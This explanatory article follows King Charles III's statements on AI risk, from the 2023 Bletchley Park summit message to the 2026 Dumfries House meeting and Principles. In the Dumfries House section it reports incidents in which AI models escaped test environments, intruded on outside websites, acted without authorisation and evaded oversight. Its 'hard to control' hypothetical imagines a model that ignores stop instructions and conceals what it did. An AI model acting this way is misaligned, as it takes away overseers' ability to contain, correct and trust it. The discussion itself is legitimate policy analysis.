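# King Charles III's public statements on the risks of artificial intelligence

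## The 2023 Bletchley Park message and the copy given to Jensen Huang

Charles III, King of the United Kingdom since September 2022, is a constitutional monarch who acts on the advice of elected ministers. Eastern Eye (2025), a British newspaper, describes him as "constitutionally required to stay above politics", but notes that he has spoken about wars and other crises. He has also spoken about the dangers of artificial intelligence since November 2023, when he sent a recorded message to an international summit. Two years later he handed a copy of the message to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. In September 2026 he brought AI companies together at Dumfries House in Scotland. That meeting produced ten voluntary principles, and he hosted their launch in December 2026.

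The debate the King joined is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers worry that people could use these systems to do harm (misuse) and that the systems could act beyond human direction (loss of control). Some think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

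To discuss these dangers, Rishi Sunak's government hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where Allied codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Nearly thirty governments, including those of China and the United States, sent representatives, as did the leading AI companies. Sunak had explained his reasons six days earlier in a speech, published as the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", but could not do the work alone because "AI does not respect borders".

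### The message of 1 November 2023

The King recorded his message at Buckingham Palace before leaving on a state visit to Kenya, and the organisers played it in the opening session of the summit, which he did not attend. The Independent's *King Charles says AI could ‘completely transform life as we know it’* called it a "surprise summit speech". Laura Elston's *King warns of urgent need to ‘combat significant risks of powerful AI’* (2023) quoted it at the greatest length.

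The King called the rise of AI "one of the greatest technological leaps in the history of human endeavour". He said that "many of the greatest thinkers of our age" consider it no less significant than fire, electricity, nuclear fission and the web, but reporters mostly presented these comparisons as his own. He also attributed to others the most alarming idea in the message, that AI is advancing towards models that "some predict could surpass human abilities, even human understanding". In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not say whether he shared this prediction. In Elston's summary, the King says that the speed of AI's advance could surpass human understanding, which is a different and less guarded claim.

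The King described AI's benefits before its risks, and in more detail. He said AI might help doctors to treat and perhaps cure cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. It might speed the journey to net zero, the point at which people put no more greenhouse gas into the air than they take out, and open an era of "potentially limitless clean, green energy". It might also make everyday life a bit easier. To realise these benefits, he said, "we must work together on combating its significant risks too". This makes safety a precondition of progress rather than something to trade against it, which suits a speaker who has to avoid taking sides. Ministers used the same construction eight days later in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where they credited Sunak's October speech with the thought that to seize the benefits of AI, "we must tackle the risks".

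The King presented the risks as duties, saying it was "incumbent on those with responsibility" to protect people's privacy and livelihoods, secure democracies from harm, and ensure that everyone shared in the benefits. He tied privacy and livelihoods to psychological as well as economic well-being. Changes on this scale, he said, always bring "profound challenges, especially in preparing for unintended consequences". Most of this concerns familiar social harms such as lost work, lost privacy and damaged politics. "Unintended consequences" could include loss of control, but it could as easily mean unemployment, and he did not say which he meant.

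The King argued that because AI "does not respect international boundaries", governments need "international coordination and collaboration". Fox News' *King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit* (2023) quotes the first phrase, and *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, an account of the summit by the trade association ADS, quotes the second. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a country that tests its own models is still exposed to models built elsewhere.

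The King's reasoning also matched the government's nearly word for word. Besides Sunak's line about borders, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, made a similar argument earlier in summit week at the AI Fringe, a programme of events around the summit. According to the UK Government's *Secretary of State speech to AI Fringe*, she said that AI "does not respect geographical boundaries" and spoke of bringing "our enormous collective strength to bear". The King's appeal also used the phrase "collective strength". The overlap proves little about who wrote what, because stock phrases are widely reused and none of these reporters named a drafter. Still, wording this close suggests that the King's staff worked from a government brief or that officials helped write the text, so the message may not be purely a personal statement of belief.

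The climate analogy sounds more like the King's own, since he had campaigned on the environment for decades before his accession. In the passage quoted by Nordot, a news-sharing site, he said that the international community had "sought" to tackle climate change, "to light a path to net zero", and that it had to address the risks of AI in a similar way, with "a sense of urgency, unity and collective strength". Both problems cross borders, and in both a state that holds back loses out while others gain. But climate diplomacy has treaties, national targets and a quantity that scientists can measure, emissions, and the King pointed to no counterpart for AI. The climate record is also not an obvious example of what urgency and unity can achieve, and the King said only that countries had tried to tackle the problem, not that they had succeeded.

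In the quoted passages, the King named no law, company or regulator. He did not ask anyone to pause development or submit a model for testing, though Sunak told the BBC that week that "governments or external people" had to do such testing, and that Britain had already put £100 million into the task force that would become the Safety Institute. The King also did not mention extinction, which Elon Musk, who attended the summit, had been raising in public. Fox News read the message as placing responsibility on the governments that had signed the summit's declaration, but "those with responsibility" is vaguer and would equally cover the company heads in the audience. The vague wording made the message easy for everyone present to accept, but it also made it impossible to check later whether they had done as the King asked.

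### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments at the summit had settled their joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, before the organisers played the King's message. Elston wrote in her report on the opening session that delegates had "already agreed" the declaration, so the message cannot have produced it. If there was any influence, it more likely ran from the diplomats' drafts to the King's script. He closed by thanking the delegates for laying the foundations of a "lasting consensus", which was a fair description of work already under way.

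Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The declaration is more specific than anything reporters quoted from the King. The signatories saw the main safety risks at the "frontier", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and some narrower systems that could do harm. They wrote that these risks could come from "intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", both partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said that developers of frontier systems have "a particularly strong responsibility"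 for safety, which they should meet through measures including testing and evaluation.

The Bletchley Declaration went further than the King on the severity of the risk, its causes and who should answer for it, though neither used the word "extinction". The King went further on democracy and livelihoods, speaking of democracies as "ours" and of livelihoods as something to protect. The Declaration, which China and Saudi Arabia signed, does not mention democracy, and it mentions employment only as one of several fields where people already use AI and where risks arise.

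The Declaration creates hardly any obligations. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to those risks, each according to "national circumstances". They also said that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The firmest commitment was to meet again. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host a full one a year after Bletchley.

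### State occasions before the prize

The King returned to the subject within a week, when he opened Parliament with a speech that ministers had written to set out the government's plans. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2023* (2023) includes a line that Britain would continue to lead international discussions "to ensure that Artificial Intelligence is developed safely".

After that, his formal speeches contain very little about AI. On 21 November 2023 he gave a banquet for the president of South Korea, whose government had just agreed to host the next summit. The full text of his speech, the Royal Family's *The King's speech at the State Banquet for the Republic of Korea* (2023), mentions smartphones, semiconductors and cyber experts, but not artificial intelligence. His speech at the banquet for the French president on 8 July 2025 has one sentence on the subject. The Royal Family's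 *The King's speech at the French State Banquet* (2025) quotes him as saying that British and French experts would work together on "how we harness Artificial Intelligence for the good". The phrase implies that people might harness it for other ends, but he did not say so.

On 17 September 2025 the King hosted President Trump at Windsor Castle. In the Royal Family's *The King's speech at the US State Banquet* (2025), he welcomed "new partnership agreements on technology" and the prosperity they might bring, but did not name AI. If Huang's recollection is right, this was probably the dinner at which the King told him he wanted to speak to him.

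### St James's Palace, 5 November 2025

On 5 November 2025, the King presented the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, which the press often compares to a Nobel prize, at St James's Palace in London. The 2025 prize went to seven people for their part in modern machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data. John Hopfield, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had turned computing systems inspired by the brain into working models. Fei-Fei Li had shown the importance of good datasets for training those models and measuring their progress. Jensen Huang and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, had developed the hardware on which the algorithms run. The King also gave the previous year's prize to two pioneers of wind power, Andrew Garrad and Henrik Stiesdal.

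*King warns of AI risks as he hands out awards*, in The Independent, has the fullest account of the exchange with Huang. Huang told reporters that the first thing the King said to him was "I need to talk to you". The King reminded him of the earlier conversation at the state dinner and gave him what Huang called a letter. *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers*, from the BBC, identified it as a copy of the Bletchley message.

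Nearly all of this account, including the opening words, the approach at the dinner and the manner of the handover, comes from Huang's remarks after the ceremony. *'I need to talk to you!'* (Henderson, 2025), a GB News report from the same evening, repeats these details from the same source. None of the three reports cites the Palace or a second witness. There is no particular reason to doubt Huang, since he was describing a public occasion to a group of journalists within hours, but the exact phrases depend on his memory of a brief exchange.

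Other accounts also show the King's interest in the subject. The Independent reported, without relying on Huang, that the King warned a group of the winners that "there's a lot of bad actors around" and described the pace at which new technologies emerge as "just rapid". Li said that she and the King had talked briefly about making sure that AI does good and that people stay aware of the risks. She thought he was "obviously aware" of AI's human impact. The remark about bad actors is a warning about misuse, which he had not singled out in the quoted parts of the 2023 message. However, it is a single clause from a conversation at a prize-giving, which is too little to support general conclusions about his views.

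Huang said that the King "cares very deeply about AI safety", believes in the technology's "incredible capability" to revolutionise Britain and the world, and wants to remind people that it "could be used for good and for evil". The BBC reported part of this as what the King had written. However, neither "incredible capability" nor the pairing of good and evil appears in the passages that journalists quoted in 2023, where the nearest phrase is the hope that AI will be "a force for good in this world". When someone asked whether the King himself uses AI, Huang replied that he was going to read the letter thoroughly. He had apparently not yet studied the text he was summarising, and was perhaps drawing as much on his conversation with the King. His summary matches the message's general view that AI has great promise and real dangers, and that safety should accompany progress. It omits the points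 that would require the most from governments, which are the argument about borders and the comparison with climate change, as well as the references to jobs, privacy and democracy.

The King's choice of recipient is more significant than the text. Two of the other laureates, Bengio and Hinton, had already warned that AI threatens humanity's existence. Huang ran the company whose chips power much of the industry, and investors valued it that week at $5 trillion. Politics had also changed since 2023. The BBC noted that Trump was urging AI companies to move fast. The successor to the Bletchley summit, held earlier in 2025, was called the AI *Action* Summit. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had discouraged the word "safety" because "it makes us sound like we're afraid". Whoever drafted the message, giving it to Huang took a little more initiative than delivering it in 2023, when the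 King was repeating his government's line to an audience that had come to hear it.

Huang accepted the copy politely, and these reports mention no promise from him about how Nvidia would behave. He told the BBC that Britain was well placed to benefit from "an industrial revolution that's happening right now" and that it was up to the country to take the opportunity. Nvidia was among the American firms then investing billions of dollars in British data centres.

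The King did not repeat the warning in his next big speeches. Four weeks after the ceremony, he told the German president that their two countries believed "progress is only meaningful when it genuinely serves humanity". That principle could apply to AI safety, but the technologies he listed in the Royal Family's *The King's speech at the German State Banquet* (2025) were fusion, quantum technology and space research. On 28 April 2026 he addressed both houses of the US Congress. The Royal Family's *The King's Address to the Joint Meeting of Congress in Washington* (2026) mentions AI once, paired with drug discovery among partnerships "holding the promise of saving countless lives". He did raise an unwelcome subject in that speech, telling Congress that "the collapse of critical natural systems" threatened prosperity and national security. But although most of the leading AI companies are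 based in the US, he gave its legislators only the hopeful half of his Bletchley message.

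## The September 2026 meeting with AI companies at Dumfries House

On 17 September 2026 the King brought AI executives, a government minister and a few outside thinkers to Dumfries House, a country house in Ayrshire, Scotland. He had spoken at events organised by others at Bletchley and St James's Palace, but he hosted this meeting himself and opened it with a much darker speech than his 2023 message.

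The King's Foundation, which has its headquarters at Dumfries House, ran the event with the King's Trust, the Sustainable Markets Initiative and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *King Charles to tell AI leaders to keep the technology in the service…* (Stanciuc, 2026). Charles founded all of these except Ditchley, an independent British charity that has hosted confidential discussions of international affairs for decades. Ditchley facilitated the sessions.

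Reporters could quote the opening speeches, but the discussions were private and the King took no part in them. At a conference in early 2025, the Ditchley Foundation let guests use what they heard but barred them from disclosing who had said it. If the same rule applied at Dumfries House, an executive could have admitted doubts in front of rivals without being named in the press.

The organisers asked the guests to consider whether they could agree on principles for the future use of AI. *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the principles would treat AI as a tool for upholding human dignity and helping people and the planet to flourish, as well as a source of capability and efficiency. Competitors can discuss such principles without first settling whether governments should regulate them or they should all slow down.

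The talks seem to have lasted a single day. After they ended, James Arroyo, the head of the Ditchley Foundation, spoke of "the really useful exchanges we had today", as quoted in NigerianEye's *AI poses an existential threat to mankind* (2026). Politico had expected about 30 people from the industry, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. Bloomberg later also gave a figure of about 30, according to Stan's *We will not lose control of our destiny* (2026), but it included policymakers and researchers, so probably fewer people came from companies than Politico had expected.

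The Express Tribune's *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026), a Reuters report, names the main guests. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis, the founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, attended. OpenAI sent Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, and Anthropic sent Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, represented the British government. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also attended. The report names nobody from Meta or any Chinese developer.

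### The argument over a slowdown

The meeting took place during a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a grave warning about the technology's risks. The Express Tribune reported that two Anthropic researchers had warned that rapid advances could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued in an essay that AI companies might have to develop the technology more slowly. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) reports that he also proposed that companies and countries agree on a coordinated plan for doing so.

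Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a slowdown, arguing that market forces and the risk of lawsuits were the best safeguards. Other critics suspected that executives wanted rules that would preserve their companies' lead, or an excuse to cut their enormous spending. President Trump and members of his government said they would not constrain the industry, because doing so might give China the advantage. Trump also dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax", according to Dominican Republic Post's *The UK’s King Charles warns AI leaders of ‘existential dangers’* (2026), a copy of an Al Jazeera report. The report quotes only that word, so it is unclear which concerns he meant.

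The meeting followed recent incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly broke out of their test environments and intruded on outside websites. The day before the meeting, OpenAI reported six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, such as models acting without authorisation or evading oversight.

The Next Web described the plans for the meeting and some of the guests on 8 September. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, so the King did not call the meeting in response to it. But the argument affected what he said, since he referred to warnings from the people who make AI.

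### The King's opening remarks

The King called the substance and pace of AI's development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He spoke briefly about the benefits, saying that AI was already showing an immense capacity to improve and save life, for example in medicine. He then said that its creators were "increasingly warning" that it might develop "darker capacities – perhaps even to take life".

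His clearest warning was about misuse. He said there was an urgent need to think about the "existential dangers" of AI "falling into the wrong hands", where someone might use it to catastrophic effect. The danger he described here was people using AI to do harm, as in his remark about "bad actors" the previous November. NigerianEye's headline, that AI poses an existential threat to mankind, is broader than his claim because it leaves out the "wrong hands".

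His references to loss of control are harder to interpret. He asked, "Surely we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" This came directly after the sentence about wrong hands, so he may have meant control over who obtains the technology, over the technology itself, or both. He also told the executives that people who value humanity's "vital moral component" were anxious for reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls". Losing control of our destiny sounds like what safety researchers fear, but "souls" suggests a moral or spiritual loss that could happen even if humans kept full control of AI. Press reports based on the extracts the Palace released in advance end the quotation at "destiny", which makes the line sound more technical than in Stan's longer quotation.

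The order of his argument is also odd. He began with the creators' warnings, and much of that month's debate was about AI systems that nobody could control. He then moved, with the words "in this regard", to the danger of bad people obtaining AI systems. Protecting against one danger does not remove the other, because a group could use a well-behaved system to attack others, and responsible people could still lose control of theirs. The King may have meant to cover both, but he used the word "existential" only for misuse.

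Even so, the speech was considerably stronger than the Bletchley message. The quoted parts of that message warned of "significant risks", while in the speech he spoke of existential dangers, of AI taking life and of acting before it was too late. He was also clearer about who should act. The earlier message placed duties on "those with responsibility", but at Dumfries House he spoke of "the task before you" and "your reassurance" to the executives in front of him. The News International's *Palace releases King Charles message as monarch warns AI leaders* (2026) also quotes him as saying that fundamental principles "should – and must – guide" the development of AI.

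The King softened much of this with phrases like "if I may say so" and "there seems urgency". He attributed the idea that AI might take life to the people creating it, much as he had attributed the boldest prediction in 2023 to others. But "deeply concerning" was his own judgement, which is hard to reconcile with a royal official's earlier statement to Politico that the King would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate".

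He also asked the guests to consider how to "build international cooperation and consensus" on harnessing AI safely without leaving any nation behind. At Bletchley he had argued for cooperation because AI crosses borders, and governments had been the obvious audience. At Dumfries House he was speaking mainly to companies, which can share test results or agree on standards but cannot make treaties. The wish to leave no nation behind concerns who benefits from AI more than how to contain it.

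The King did not take a side on whether AI development should slow down, the question that divided his guests. He said that the pace of AI was a concern, which Amodei's supporters could welcome, and like Amodei he wanted countries to cooperate. But in the reported passages he did not ask anyone to slow down, and ABC News noted that he named no countries or companies. His call for control "before it is all too late" could mean slower AI development or faster work on safeguards.

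### Harmony and the service of nature

The King told the executives that their task was "not merely to advance technology" but to keep it "firmly in the service of humanity, community and the natural world". Few people would include the natural world in a warning about AI safety, although data centres' energy use had become a common complaint. But Charles has long argued that people should work in harmony with nature. By this he means that a technique is good only if it sustains the living systems around it, no matter how well it does what it was designed to do.

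In *The State of the Global Environment*, a speech he gave in New Zealand as Prince of Wales, Charles used farming as his example. He said industrial agriculture produced about a fifth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and did more than anything else to reduce biodiversity. He described vast single-crop plantations as desecrating nature "instead of working in harmony with her". He did not want people to give up farming or technology. He thought solutions already existed in every sector of the economy, and that governments could bring them into use by redirecting the "perverse" incentives that rewarded damage.

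His remarks on AI follow the same pattern: he accepts the technology and asks what it serves. But the word "harmony" does not appear in the reported passages, so the link to it is an inference from his earlier speeches. In the farming speech he identified what was driving the damage as well as what should change. At Dumfries House he told companies to put safety at the heart of AI, but in the passages reporters quoted he did not discuss the competition and investment that push them to move quickly.

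### How Hassabis and Huang replied

Hassabis came closest to sharing the King's alarm. In his opening remarks he said that the chance of "something bad accidentally happening" was "definitely non-zero". He described the recent incidents with rogue AI agents as the beginnings of this, and said that much more serious biological and nuclear threats might follow. The word "accidentally" covers the kind of failure that the King had left vague. But "non-zero" gives almost no indication of how likely Hassabis thinks such an accident is, since it could mean one chance in a million or one in two.

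He also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was a few years away. That would leave little time to build the "means of control" the King wanted. Huang had declared about two weeks earlier that AGI had already arrived, so two of the most prominent guests disagreed about whether it existed yet. Friar called for joint work on safety.

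Huang spoke after the King and argued that each company should judge for itself when a product is ready. If a product was not safe enough, he said, the company should "hold it back and keep engineering". He told broadcasters that companies had to become much more rigorous about this, and added, "You should go as fast as you can, but no faster than that." He also wanted to "debunk some of the myths" about AI, and said it would help medicine and create jobs in new industries.

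This view has some merit, since the engineers who build a system usually know more about its faults than a regulator does, and a company that releases a dangerous product risks losing customers and damaging its reputation. But Huang's rule applies at release, and some of the incidents that alarmed people that month happened before release, when models escaped from testing. A company that holds back an unready model still has to keep it contained. The rule also gives each company a reason to worry that a rival will be less careful, the problem Amodei's coordinated plan was meant to solve. Nvidia would probably lose chip sales in a slowdown, though critics suspected Amodei of self-interest too.

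Huang called his position "responsible optimism" and told reporters that the King had been one of the first people to express it to him. The phrase does not appear in the King's reported remarks. The King might well agree that AI is promising and needs care, but Huang, not the King, concluded that companies should supply that care themselves.

### Convening power

The King can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, but he has no authority over what they do or decide. The royal official who spoke to Politico called this convening power his unique ability as sovereign, and the King had used it on other global issues since his years as Prince of Wales.

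An invitation from a king is flattering and awkward to refuse. Accepting it commits an executive to little more than a day, because nobody will ask for a vote or a signature. The King also neither competes with the guests nor regulates them, which makes it easier to accept. The News International's preview of the meeting, *King Charles poses as 'neutral convenor' in AI leaders huddle in Scotland* (2026), used the term "neutral convenor" for him. The Next Web thought that executives who ignore most invitations would accept this one. The guest list partly supports that view, since two founders came, but OpenAI and Anthropic sent executives below their chief executives.

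The King had also been getting to know these people. He met Huang and executives from Apple, Amazon and Google on his visit to Washington in April 2026, and Huang and Altman had attended the Windsor banquet for Trump in September 2025. Some guests may have had their own reasons for attending. In July, Hassabis had called for a global AI standards organisation based in the United States, and a private meeting of senior people is an easy way to find out who might support one.

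Britain's position in AI also gave the meeting some weight. ABC News described the country's role as smaller than that of the United States or China but still vital, citing its well-regarded AI Security Institute and the researchers the country produces, including Hassabis and Coxon. But Britain's official dealings with Washington were going badly. The two governments had announced a Tech Prosperity Deal during Trump's visit, and trade disagreements later led to its suspension. The Next Web suggested that the King was starting to look like "the channel that still functions". That seems too generous, because a private discussion cannot replace an agreement between governments.

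The King's power to convene has little effect on people who stay away, and he cannot make those who attend keep their word. The decisions that mattered most lay with American companies, their Chinese rivals and a US government that had just rejected constraints. Confidentiality lets executives speak frankly, but it also means the public cannot learn whether any of them gave the King the reassurance he had asked for. Stan reported that they made no public commitments that day. The Palace expected the meeting to start work on common principles for the development and use of AI.

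## The ten Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, eleven weeks after the Dumfries House meeting, the Ditchley Foundation published the principles that the Palace had hoped for, ten in all. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace that day for the people who had worked on the text.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that the wording "evolved" through further confidential discussions that Ditchley facilitated. The foundation had worked on AI for a decade. Before the Bletchley summit, Ditchley and Berkeley had held a preparatory discussion that included Chinese participants.

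Accounts differ on who wrote the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, credits Ditchley with drafting them. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes something closer to a code of values that the companies helped to draft. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that Ditchley developed the text in talks with the participants, which is probably right. The King said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but he did not say what the disagreement was about. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which company asked for which phrase, or what the drafters took out.

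Andy Burnham, the prime minister, attended the reception with people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, government, universities and charities. Ditchley also mentions "other major technology companies" without naming them, so it is unclear whether Meta or any Chinese developer took part.

### What the principles ask for

Each principle has a short headline and a set of "practical implications", some of which Thesis9 summarises from a report in Politico.

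The first headline calls AI "an essential engine of human progress", which describes the technology without recommending any action. "Essential" implies that progress would suffer without AI, and people who want to delay a new system would have to answer that. The second headline, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", provides some balance.

ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that developers must also address AI's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". In his speech at Dumfries House, the King had used the word "existential" only for AI in the wrong hands. The published text goes further, since unintended consequences would include accidents and loss of control.

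Two of the principles deal with accountability. One is that power "carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable", but it doesn't specify to whom the powerful should answer. The other is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". One of its practical implications, and the most concrete idea in the reported text, is that when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions, in fields such as health, justice, education and security, anyone affected should have a human being to appeal to. For example, a prisoner whom software had rated too dangerous for parole could ask a person to review the case. How much this would help depends on whether that person has the time and authority to overrule the software.

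The Dumfries House Principles call for AI to be "safe, honest, and transparent", which means developers should build in these qualities from the start. The qualities can conflict, because publishing every detail of how a model works may help someone misuse it, and the headline does not rank them. The practical implications also emphasise protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation by AI. A chatbot that played on a child's loneliness to prolong a conversation would be an obvious breach. Another principle extends these requirements to the physical world, which presumably means robots, vehicles and perhaps weapons. This is relevant to the King's warning in September that AI might develop the capacity to take life.

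The drafters also want AI to serve the environment as well as people, and they want its benefits and burdens "shared fairly". Data centres are the clearest example of a burden, since people nearby have to live with them while users everywhere benefit. In the practical implications, the drafters acknowledge the local backlash and warn that infrastructure may not be environmentally or politically sustainable if companies build it without involving the community or if it damages the environment. This warning appeals to the companies' self-interest more than to their sense of duty. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), a notice from the King's Foundation, emphasises the environment more than most press reports do and refers to "drawing on the wisdom of the natural world".

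The last two principles are hopes about work and education. AI "can and should" expand opportunities for fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity, and bring more of the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people. In his Bletchley message the King had spoken of protecting livelihoods, which is harder to promise. AI could create many fulfilling jobs and still put a larger number of people out of work, which would be consistent with the headline of the principle on work.

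### Accountability and control

Some reports made the Principles sound stricter than the Principles' own headlines. According to ABC News, humans must always be in control of AI because the "stakes are ultimate", and LaCasse also describes human control as permanent. But the relevant headline is about accountability, and only where the stakes are ultimate. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters report, is closer to the original wording in describing humans "retaining responsibility for decisions with the greatest consequences".

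Accountability and control differ in practice. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system adjust patients' drug doses overnight with no doctor watching. The medical director can be accountable, because she approved the system and will face the inquiry if a patient dies, but nobody is in control of the doses when the system changes them.

People who expect to answer for a disaster have a reason to prevent it, so accountability still does some good in advance. It does the least good when the harm is permanent. "Ultimate" stakes presumably include catastrophes from which people could not recover, and afterward there might be nobody left to hold anyone to account.

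One could argue for a more demanding reading, in which accountability does not "hold" if the person responsible cannot stop the system. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, seems to have read the Principles in roughly this way. He said in Ditchley's announcement that engineers had to turn them into practice by being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being "equipped to intervene when things go wrong". The ability to intervene is much closer to control, but this is Lazar's account of work still to be done.

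"Prudence at the frontier" is vaguer still, because it sets no threshold at which a company should stop or add safeguards. A threshold could be a model's test result or a capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Without one, almost any policy can count as prudent, including both Huang's advice in September to go as fast as you can "but no faster than that" and Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown. This may be why companies that disagreed so openly in September could all work on the same text.

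Hassabis was more specific in his own remarks. ABC News quotes him as saying that researchers needed "time and space to get the science right", and that the time available for this was getting shorter. He also wanted "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", or about ten times as much, to go into safety and security research. Outsiders could roughly check a company's progress towards such a target, but it does not appear in the headlines or in the practical implications that reporters described.

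### A model that is hard to control

Suppose a company has finished a new model and found in its own tests that the model sometimes ignores instructions to stop and then hides what it has done. A rival is a few weeks from releasing something similar, and the company's managers consult the Principles.

The design principle is the biggest obstacle to a release. It is hard to call a model safe if it ignores instructions, or honest if it conceals its actions. But the principle's headline sets no test for either quality, so the managers could reply that they have added filters and monitoring and that the product as a whole is safe. Prudence might mean waiting six months or releasing the model to a few customers first. The managers could satisfy the narrower reading of the accountability principle by naming an executive who will answer for the decision. The right to appeal to a human would matter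 only if a customer later used the model to make decisions about people. A manager who wanted to go ahead could also cite the first principle, since holding back an "essential engine of human progress" has drawbacks too.

The headlines and reported implications would not oblige the company to show its test results to a government or let outsiders examine the model. "Transparent by design" suggests disclosure, but it could equally describe a system whose workings users can inspect, even if the company withholds its test results. The company might also restrict the model to its own staff, who could lose control of it just as customers could.

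The Principles would therefore give the managers some good questions to answer themselves. This is roughly what Ditchley intended, since its announcement describes the Principles as a frame of human values and limits that can help people "ask the right questions" when AI presents new dilemmas.

American developers had accepted more definite obligations at home. LaCasse reports that they agreed deadlines with the White House's AI task force under a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", formalised in September. The task force expected them to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. If the company in the example had done all this, an outside evaluator might at least see the worrying results. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what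 would happen to a company that missed one.

### Legal status and signatures

The Principles have no legal force. Ditchley says its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and as a charity it has no power to create one. Thesis9 notes that there are no penalties and that no organisation checks whether companies comply. Ditchley's announcement contains nothing that a court could enforce, although LaCasse wrote on the day of publication that it was unclear whether the Principles were binding.

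Reports disagree about whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories", and Thesis9 writes that companies "have put their names to" the values. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agreement but reports that the Principles "carry no list of signatories". Ditchley's own account does not mention a signature. It says the guests at the Palace, including participants from the companies, had "contributed to the development of the Principles".

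Most likely, nobody formally signed the principles, and some reporters treated taking part as agreeing. Ditchley would have had every reason to announce signatures if it had collected any. But someone can help improve a text without promising that their employer will follow it.

OpenAI came close to publicly endorsing the principles. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads the company's work with national governments, said "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI". He added that the people building AI had to make sure that "safety sets the pace of progress" and that humans never lose control of it. His statement is stronger than the headlines and would be awkward for OpenAI if it released the model in the example. It is also more than the companies offered in September, when Stan reported no commitments, but Osborne did not say what OpenAI would do differently.

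### The King's remarks at the reception

The King told his guests that the issue of responsible AI development had become "even more acute" since September. He hoped that their conversations would continue and lead to "more rapid and practical implementation" of the Principles, "as clearly we have little time to lose". In his earlier speeches he had attributed his most alarming statements to other people, but in the reported passages he presented both judgements as his own. He was asking people to apply the Principles faster, and still had not taken a side on whether AI development should slow down.

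According to Thesis9, the King said the Principles could never be the last word on a technology that changes so quickly. He praised the participants' "remarkable willingness to listen", which he admitted might not sound "particularly revolutionary".

One passage is more confident than anything in his September speech. He said that the decisions and their consequences would remain ours, and that "the future, ultimately, will remain ours to shape". At Dumfries House he had asked the executives for reassurance that humanity would not lose control of its destiny, and here he seemed to offer that reassurance himself. He had just spoken of "obligations on all of us", so he may have meant only that people cannot blame machines for their own choices. If he meant it as a prediction, he was assuming that humans will keep control, which many safety researchers doubt.

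The King also said that technological progress and human values "are not opposing forces" and could develop in harmony, returning to one of his earlier themes. He wanted humanity, "as part of nature", to remain sacred. ABC News reported that he had directly linked harmony to AI at the September meeting, saying that people should consider innovation "within the wider systems upon which we all depend". Previously, the connection between AI and his environmental philosophy had to be inferred from his older speeches.

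### Voluntary principles or law

Most of the reported reactions were warm. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called the Principles "timely". Hassabis said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by. He also argued that developers should build AI as a tool for science and progress, not as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity" to which humans might cede control. The Principles leave part of that issue open, since Ditchley says they cannot resolve what AI's "ultimate form" should be.

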